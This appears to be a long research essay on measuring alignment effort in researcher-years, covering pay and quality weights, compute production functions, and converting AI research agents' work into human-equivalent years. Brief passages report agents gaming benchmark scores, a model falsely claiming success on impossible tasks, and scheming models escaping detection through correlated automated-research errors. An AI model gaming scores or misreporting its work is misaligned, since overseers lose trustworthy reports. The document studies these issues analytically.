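Weighting researchers by pay can mislead because alignment researchers can often do other work in AI, which affects their salaries. An engineer who can train and test large models for a safety team can usually do the same for a team that is making models more capable. To keep her, an employer has to offer close to what capabilities work would pay. If investors put much more money into AI and companies compete for engineers, her salary may double while her alignment research stays the same. A pay-weighted count would then count her work as twice as much alignment effort.

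Pay also varies with the employer. Someone who leaves an AI company for a nonprofit may accept a large pay cut to do research they consider more important. Weighting by salary would count the move as a loss of effort, even if the person now does better work. One commenter on the student's calculator had assumed that donating a safety researcher's salary, say $50,000 a year, would do as much good as being the researcher, but changed their mind after reading the post. A salary reflects what an employer had to pay for someone's time, which can be far from what the research was worth.

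### When the reference researcher changes

Quality weights correct for differences between researchers, but the unit can still drift because the weights are relative to a reference. The Center's definition uses average ability in the machine-learning community without specifying the year. Suppose a researcher is twice as productive as the average and so has an ability of 2. If the average doubles while her output stays the same, her ability falls to 1 and her year is worth half as many QARYs. If her output doubles along with everyone else's, her QARYs stay the same even though she produces twice as much. The average could also fall, for example if many newcomers joined at once.

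Way and colleagues faced a moving average of this kind. Over about 45 years, the number of papers an average computer science professor published per year rose by roughly one per decade. They therefore converted all publications into 2011 equivalents, which also corrected for gaps in their database. This lets them compare professors from different generations, but it treats the rise in publishing like inflation. If professors in 2011 really did get more done per year than earlier professors, the adjustment removes a change that someone converting effort into a date needs to know about.

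Fixing the reference at the average researcher of 2023 would solve part of the problem. Each later count would need an estimate of how much that person would have achieved with the tools of 2023, which gets harder to estimate as the tools change and fewer people work in the old way. The reference topic, adversarial robustness, would need a date too. If it became half as useful while trojans remained equally useful, the relevance of trojans would rise from 10 to 20, and everyone working on them would supply twice as many QARYs without doing anything differently.

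## Counting computing power together with people

Computing power, or compute, is one of the tools that change what a researcher can do. Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, such as training a model with a modified method and testing whether it behaves differently. A researcher with a large cluster of chips can run experiments that a researcher with a laptop can't, yet each counts as one researcher-year in a headcount. The Center for AI Safety's quality weights wouldn't distinguish them either, because its formula has no term for equipment.

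People who want to count compute think of effort in an experimental field as researchers plus the experiments they can run. The budgets of AI companies support this view. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that the leading companies spend 59–75% of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers. If so, counting only the researchers leaves out about two thirds of these companies' research spending.

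Computing power and people can't simply be added together. Anyone who counts both has to decide how much extra computing power can make up for a shortage of people, and vice versa.

### The production function

Economists deal with this by using a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Most of the debate about compute uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

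F = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is the number of researchers, K is the compute they have for experiments, and F is the effective research effort. Compute that runs AI agents in place of researchers counts toward L. All three quantities equal 1 at the starting point. There, 1% more compute raises F by α%, and 1% more researchers raise it by (1 − α)%, where the weight α lies between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, reverses the inner one, so doubling both inputs doubles F.

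The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimizing employer would use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the total. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α·L^(1−α), which has no upper limit.

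Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives an example with equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If compute stays at 1 and the number of researchers, L, doubles from 1 to 2, L^ρ becomes 2^−0.2, or about 0.87. Averaging that with the 1 from compute gives 0.935, and 0.935 to the power −5 is about 1.4. Twice as many researchers therefore supply about 1.4 times the effort, and ten times as many supply about 2.8 times. As L grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero, so adding researchers without adding compute can never raise effort above 0.5 to the power −5, or 32, times the original.

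This lowers q in the formula that converts effort into a date. If the field grows tenfold and gets no more compute, the average researcher-year contributes 28% as much as before, even though the researchers are no less able. If compute also grows tenfold, its contribution doesn't change.

The table shows how much effort a larger workforce would supply with the original compute and equal weights.

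| Elasticity σ | Exponent ρ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A thousand times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The rows differ enormously in the last column but hardly at all in the third. The exact elasticity matters a great deal in a scenario with millions of automated researchers, but much less, at least within this range, for a field of several hundred people that might grow tenfold.

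The weight α can matter just as much for a field of that size. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of spending should equal its weight, so Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest that α is about two thirds. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, ten times the researchers would supply 2.2 times the effort, compared with 3.2 times under equal weights.

### Estimates from four AI companies

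Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. They were interested in the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their own software faster and faster without any new hardware. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

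θ·A^φ·F^λ.

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for some loss when many people work in parallel. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and progress can explode only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible.

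The estimate of σ assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the amount of research it wants. As compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should use more compute per employee, and the elasticity σ measures how strongly it responds. The estimate is based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Measuring compute in raw operations gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make people and compute good substitutes. Measuring it by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning research runs on models close in size to the largest of the day, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

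These two numbers imply very different contributions from a researcher with little compute. Suppose one researcher has a hundredth of her colleague's compute, and labor and compute have equal weights. With an elasticity of 2.58, she supplies about 35% as much effort as he does. With an elasticity of zero, she supplies 1%. With the elasticity of 0.83 in Davidson's example, she would supply 6%.

The two versions give different results because, relative to wages, compute became far cheaper per operation over the decade while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If compute and people were complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute as its price fell. Their spending on it instead grew faster than their spending on wages, so the two are substitutes in the first version. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest training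 runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive probably can't replace it easily, so compute and people are complements in the second version.

Whitfill and Wu don't decide between the versions. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate drastically, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

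The most serious weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. A news report had put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, so they assumed this ratio for every company in every year. But they define the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant, so a fixed ratio means the number never changes. The second version therefore can't show how companies respond when they can run more or fewer of these experiments. Its estimate depends on how headcount moved with prices and training compute. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

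The ratio may also have been wrong in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. That would make experimental compute nine times the compute for final runs instead of a third of it. Some of this gap may come from definitions, since a company could class a large unreleased run as either training or research. An error of the same proportion in every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it stayed the same.

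The other data have problems too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. The training figures come from a public list of notable models, and a company that released no major model in a year gets the previous year's figure. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu partly had to guess which chips each company was using. They also report 27 observations, but the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

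A reader of an earlier version noticed that the method implied OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute, when it had reportedly spent $1 billion in 2024. Another reader doubted that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. This reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50% and doubling its chips would raise it by only 18%, yet the company spends more on chips.

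Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the near-frontier version, which always gave an estimate close to zero or below it. The raw-compute version is less stable. It gave 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. An estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so it would make people and compute weak complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

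### When frontier models grow

If some research needs near-frontier experiments, its researcher-years can lose value even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose a safety group has enough chips for 100 near-frontier experiments this year. If the trend continues, the same chips will cover 20–25 next year and about one in three years. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.83, a hundredfold drop in experiments would cut the effort of an unchanged staff to about 6% of its original level.

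The world's supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, but the largest models are growing faster. Even a group that kept a constant share of the supply could therefore run between a sixth and a third fewer near-frontier experiments each year.

For research on models of a fixed ability, the unit drifts the other way. By one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. A group studying how a model of 2024's ability learns to hide its mistakes can therefore run about three times as many experiments as the year before on the same chips. A group looking for behaviour that appears only in the newest models gets no such benefit, because those models use the better algorithms too. Anyone estimating alignment's difficulty in researcher-years would have to specify how much of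 the work is of each kind, because over a decade the number of experiments a researcher-year allows would become very different for the two.

### Objections to a hard compute limit

The numbers used to argue for a hard limit come from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that means unlimited labour could speed up AI progress only about sixfold. Davidson had heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings of about twofold to a hundredfold.

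Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker limits, perhaps because firms eventually redesign their work around whatever input is plentiful. The industrial studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times.

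Davidson's most direct objection is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from much smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen a good deal over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

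A reader thought the second answer confused what happened worldwide with what happened at each company. A company that raises its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size, so it may not have faced a shortage. Davidson suspected that companies had expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but wasn't confident.

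The first answer depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports roughly that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. If that holds generally, researchers are unlikely to find the most valuable results on a laptop.

Another reader objected to the formula itself, using the example of a company with today's chips and one slow researcher called Bob. With an elasticity well below 1, the formula implies that even billions of superintelligent colleagues would make research only a few times faster than Bob alone, yet real companies are already much faster than that. The same problem arises for a company with today's staff and only an abacus. The reader added that compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen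 years, and human labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should by now be so scarce that adding more of the other would be useless, but companies still pay heavily for both.

Davidson agreed that this is strong evidence against low elasticities when compute means raw operations. He thought it was weaker evidence against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has grown by far less than eight orders of magnitude. He also defended his starting point, arguing that high salaries and researchers' constant requests for more chips suggest that neither input is in drastic shortage today, whereas Bob's company would have no use for more chips. Someone else pointed out that compute had also become vastly cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have bought much more of it under almost any elasticity.

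The objections make a low ceiling less likely, but they don't show that there is no ceiling. Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and finds that in this range the limit makes little difference until labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. The number of human alignment researchers will never grow nearly that much, so the relevant problem for a headcount is diminishing returns well below any ceiling. Even with no ceiling, ten times as many researchers with the same compute supply about three times the effort.

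Later work has not produced a better estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from earlier models of how AI might affect the economy. This elasticity measures how well research tasks can replace one another, and Tadepalli states that the model leaves out any limit from experimental compute.

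Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group achieves, and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They concede that a test at full scale would need as much compute as training a leading model, which few organizations can afford.

### Compute in alignment research

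All these estimates concern research that makes AI more capable. Researchers can roughly measure that field's output by how much the compute needed for a model of a given ability falls each year. Alignment has no equivalent measure, so nobody could repeat Whitfill and Wu's argument about explosive progress for alignment, even with perfect data on its budgets. The weight on compute may also be quite different for alignment. A proof about how an ideal agent would behave needs almost no compute, so for that kind of work, counting only people leaves out little of the effort.

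Other alignment work may need a lot of compute. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that researchers need ways to turn more compute into models that are more honest and follow people's intentions better, and into better monitoring, including of very large numbers of agents working together. It rejects the view that alignment is missing only one clever idea. If the essay is right, researchers have to show that a method keeps working as they put more compute into it, which they can hardly do on small machines alone. People who think alignment is close to P versus NP in difficulty would expect compute to help much less, because they think the missing part is conceptual.

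Some work falls between these cases because it needs large models but little training. Someone who tests a finished model for dangerous behaviour has to run it many times, which takes far less computing power than training a new one. She most needs permission to use the model, which a count of people and chips would leave out. If a company keeps the model private, no number of chips will replace that permission.

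Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of how much alignment research falls into each group, or a figure for how much compute safety researchers have. The nearest evidence is about what holds research back. In late 2025 MATS, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that safety organizations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Earlier, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers from the wider field and found that compute was not their main or only constraint.

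Both results suggest that headcount, or at least the number of experienced people, is still somewhat informative. They are weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, because researchers tend to choose projects that suit the machines they have. Someone who gave up on large experiments years ago may honestly report that she is short of colleagues rather than compute. CSET's respondents also weren't specifically safety researchers.

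*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of what research effort achieves come from a period when compute was growing very fast, which makes it difficult to separate the contribution of researchers from that of compute. Dearnaley's guess that alignment is 10% done relies on the progress of the last five years or so. If part of that progress came from growing compute, and compute per researcher stops growing, the next thousand researcher-years will achieve less than the last thousand did.

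Safety organizations could find out fairly easily how much this matters to them. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If managers of safety teams mostly answered that twice the researchers with the same compute would bring 1.9 times the progress, a headcount would be a nearly accurate measure of their teams' effort. If they answered 1.3, a tenfold increase in staff with no more compute would bring only about 2.4 times the progress, assuming an elasticity of 1.

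## Counting the work of AI agents as researcher-years

Chips can run both experiments and AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents that do a researcher's job count as labour in the production function, but anyone who uses the function has to decide how many researchers the agents replace.

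Some agents now carry out whole cycles of alignment research. They read earlier papers, propose a method, write the code, run the experiment, analyse the results and choose what to try next. An agent that does this with little human direction is an automated alignment researcher (AAR). A count of human researchers leaves out this work, so it misses more of the effort as agents do more of the research. Each human researcher-year then seems to produce more progress, because the agents' contribution is included in the progress but not in the count.

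The obvious remedy is to convert the agents' work into human-equivalent researcher-years, meaning the number of human researcher-years it could replace. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a reason to want such a figure. He used to judge how hard alignment was by imagining people solving it without AI help, and now thinks that was the wrong question. He expects that building AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts is much easier than building an aligned superintelligence, and that such AI could then do much of the remaining work. If so, an estimate of 100,000 human researcher-years could be correct but a poor guide to how long the work will take.

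Converting an AI agent's work into researcher-years requires a record of how much work it did, which early reports didn't always give. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour, generates similar cases and retrains the model to stop it. The agent cut one model's rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users against the facts, from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark. But the report gives neither the agent's hours nor its costs, so its work can't be converted into researcher-years.

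### Nine agents and a score

Agents have done best on gradable problems, where a score rather than expert judgment shows whether a solution works. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested agents on one such problem, weak-to-strong supervision. It is a small-scale imitation of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model using only those labels, hoping it will end up better than the weak one.

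The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the accuracy the strong model would reach if it learned from correct labels, and S is the accuracy it reaches with the teacher's labels. If W is 60%, C is 80%, and S is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a task where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared their findings and code. After a combined 800 hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

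The people and the agents had slightly different jobs. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Unlimited scoring also makes it easier for a method to score highest by luck, so a better check is whether the methods work on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

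The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had scored 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. They tried only one method, and they suspect that their crude way of reading the model's preferences explains the small gain. The trial is therefore weak evidence that agents' methods fail on large models, but the April study still has no evidence that a method scoring 0.97 on a small model would help much in training a large one.

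### Agents against one-off human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, retraining a small open model to do better on three to five benchmarks. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator then calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score each method had closed, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

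For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored these ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass that idea.

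Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see their scores and try again. They also warn that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck.

The scoring especially disadvantaged people with only one attempt, because it used the geometric mean of a method's results across benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who could see which benchmark showed no improvement might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On the other four failures, the agents took longer to outscore the best human idea, 8.6 hours on average.

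On deception, the agents' advantage depends heavily on which human is the standard. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against an average of 20% for six researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so one researcher must have closed roughly two thirds of the gap with an idea she had no chance to revise. At their core, both methods trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

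In 30 further runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Problems with good benchmarks may therefore no longer need an experienced researcher to choose the direction. However, both groups of agents had read the same survey of published research, so they were using human ideas either way.

The August study also includes a better test on a production-grade model than the April trial. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that agents can do work that matters to a company training large models. However, the agent was trying to raise its score on the same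 automated audit that produced the 65% figure, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would persist after further training on other tasks.

Some agents in both studies tried to game the scores. The researchers disqualified the cases they caught, none of which produced a headline result.

### Three exchange rates for 800 hours

The 800 hours of the April study can be converted into researcher-years by time, cost or output. The calculations below use a working year of 2,000 hours, as the Center for AI Safety did when it defined its quality-adjusted research year.

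| Basis | Calculation | Human-equivalent researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 800 hours ÷ 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Cost | $18,000 ÷ $150 an hour ÷ 2,000 | 0.06 |
| Output | Time people would need to reach a PGR of 0.97 | Undefined |

The cost figure combines two studies. The $18,000 comes from the April study, and the hourly wage is what Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers in the August study. The studies used different agents on different problems, so 0.06 is only a rough estimate.

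The time figure treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's. This has no particular basis, since an agent may write in a minute what takes a person a morning, then spend hours on something a person would have dropped immediately. An agent can also run around the clock, so one that ran all year would supply 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 researcher-years by this measure.

Cost is a more useful measure for a funder choosing between people and agents. If the two researchers in the April study worked eight-hour days, their seven days came to 112 hours, or about $16,800 at the August wage. The agents cost about the same and made much more progress, although the $16,800 leaves out the computing the researchers used.

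A difficulty estimate has to be based on output, because it estimates how much human work a result takes. But no one has reached 0.97 by human effort alone, so there is no number of human hours to put in the table. The agents scored about 4.2 times as high as the baseline, and multiplying the baseline's 112 hours by 4.2 gives about 0.24 researcher-years, but this assumes that every part of the gap takes equal work to close. The last part may be much the hardest, and people who only tuned the four old methods might never have reached 0.97.

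The August study allows an output-based rate because the agents passed a level that people had reached. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for five agents, as the description suggests, the agents used 32 agent-hours per failure. The researchers had at most 224 hours between them for seven failures, or 32 hours per failure, so an agent-hour is worth up to one human hour. If only the winning researcher's eight hours count, an agent-hour is worth up to a quarter of a human hour.

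Both rates leave out some of the work. Chen and colleagues implemented and tested the ideas for the researchers, and other agents had surveyed the literature before the 6.4 hours began. The rates also apply only to beating an unrevised idea, a much lower standard than solving the problem.

Agents look far better value in the August study when measured by cost. Chen and colleagues put an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so 32 agent-hours cost about $128. The $4 covers only the use of the model. It leaves out the computing for experiments, which is one of the main inputs to automated research and is included in the April study's $22.

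These exchange rates also change as AI improves. If the price of running the agents halved, the same 800 hours of work would count as fewer researcher-years by cost. If a faster model did the same work in 400 hours, it would count as 0.2 researcher-years by time instead of 0.4. In both cases, progress in AI lowers the measured effort while the research stays the same. An output-based rate avoids this but would need a new estimate for each kind of problem.

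The total for the field depends heavily on whether the agents' work is counted by time or by cost. At $22 an hour, about $27 million would buy as many agent-hours as the 604 full-time technical researchers on McAleese's revised list work in a year. That would double the technical field if counted by time, but add the equivalent of about 89 researchers if counted by cost. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, once foresaw thousands of years of equivalent work being done every week. Each thousand years would take about 12,000 agents running day and night for a week, at a cost of about $44 million. A company could conceivably pay for that, but it would also need enough suitable problems to give the agents.

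### Errors that repeat

Adding up agents' hours assumes that each additional hour contributes something new. Agents built on the same model may not contribute anything new, because they tend to have the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents no separate directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches and made much less progress, though they still reached nearly three times the human baseline. Chen and colleagues' agents also converged, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique, but a wider range of ideas didn't go with better scores. Repetition seems to do limited harm when a score shows which version of an idea works best.

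It can do much more harm on problems without a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe. Someone eventually has to combine that research into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

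The difficulty lies in tasks that lack clear success criteria and that people systematically misjudge. One is judging how well a laboratory honesty test predicts a model's behavior once it has real power. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose that ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they are all wrong whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%.

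A standard formula from statistics shows what correlation does to the value of extra agents. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, their estimates are equally noisy, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent estimates. With r = 0.1, a hundred agents are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of agents is ever worth more than ten. With r = 0.5, the limit is two. Research involves more than estimating one number, and nobody seems to have measured r for alignment agents, so the formula can't supply an exchange rate. But it does show how a thousand agent-years of checking could be worth only a few.

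Human researchers make correlated errors too, because they read the same papers and learn the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but give several reasons to expect agents to be worse. Copies of a model share their weights and training data. Developers also train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Other mistakes may be hard to spot because no person would make them. For example, an agent might name the file for a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be beyond human understanding.

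The volume of agents' work is already a practical problem. The agents in the August study described 1,601 methods, and reading all the descriptions at an hour each would take a person 0.8 of a researcher-year. People can limit their reading to the best few if they trust the scores to identify them. Without scores, people would have to do much of that reading, and an accurate count of the agents' contribution would have to subtract the time it took.

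Science usually recovers from errors of judgment because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on this, since an error might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous model. Their argument is about safety, but it also complicates converting agents' work into researcher-years. Work that leads people to trust a misaligned system should count as a negative number of researcher-years, but at the time it would look the same as work that deserved full credit.

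The argument is mostly about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and they do not measure how many go undetected. Their evidence from current models comes from unusually hard cases, such as impossible coding tasks on which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. This is enough to reject a general exchange rate based on gradable problems, but not to set a rate for other kinds of work.

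### Which researcher-years agents can replace

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. The easiest to judge is what he calls "number go up" research, where success means improving a clear measurement. Both Anthropic studies are of this kind. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge because researchers have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, though they can test rival interpretations with further experiments. Conceptual research, such as clarifying what could go wrong or building an overall argument that a system is safe, is the hardest to judge. People mainly have to think and argue about it, without an experiment to settle who is right.

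Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging empirical science. He is less confident about automating conceptual research, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy can last indefinitely. He finds current models decent at philosophy, but worries that people may be unable to tell when an AI's conceptual work is good. In that case, they would also be unable to say how much human work it had replaced.

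David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, made a similar distinction and gave dates. He expected agents to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within six to twelve months of March 2026. Turning a vague worry into a precise question would take longer to automate. He thought AI might make people about twice as productive at that, with no great leap within 18 months. Deciding which research is worth doing would be automated last.

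These are one researcher's guesses, some held with low confidence. He also thinks a shortage of precise questions holds back most of the research agendas he discusses, and he notes explicit statements of this shortage in three out of five. If that is typical, agents are replacing a kind of researcher time that alignment already has enough of. A thousand human-equivalent years of running experiments would then advance the field much less than a thousand ordinary researcher-years, because researchers also spend some of their time deciding which experiments to run.

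### Two papers without a score

Africa later helped test agents on this more open-ended kind of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain type of model. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Africa and another researcher, each an author of one of the original papers, then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

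Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But both reviewers rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The reviewers found some minor results interesting and said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own.

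The agents failed mostly in judgment. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents used less than half of their model budgets.

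The three exchange rates give very different counts in researcher-years. Six days is 144 hours, so each run counts as about 0.07 researcher-years by time. Each agent spent roughly $1,000 to $1,200 on the model, which at $150 an hour buys seven or eight hours of a person's work, or about 0.004 researcher-years, excluding the cost of computing. If the output has to be a publishable answer to the question, each run counts as zero, because it produced no such answer and replaced none of the months spent on the original research. Someone who wanted only the engineering would put the output well above zero.

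Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. Bias alone seems unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI review never recommended acceptance and both papers broke the conference's page limit. A different agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The result applies to mid-2026 agents and may not hold for long. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models.

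### Can gradable work help with the rest?

One reply to these objections is to use agents only where a score can reveal their mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite the argument about undetected errors and answer that their experiments use an objective benchmark, rather than fallible human judgement, to determine whether a method works. This is a good defence of converting the August results into researcher-years at some rate, but it is incomplete because people chose the benchmarks and had to judge whether they measured what matters. Chen and colleagues call the benchmarks proxies and say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge.

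Anthropic suggests that agents may also be able to make up for poor judgment by cheaply trying hundreds of ideas, which may turn up what an experienced researcher would have picked out at once. In that case, the scarce work becomes designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. This suggestion fits both Anthropic studies well, but it doesn't help much with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe, where the agents had time and money to try more ideas and stopped anyway.

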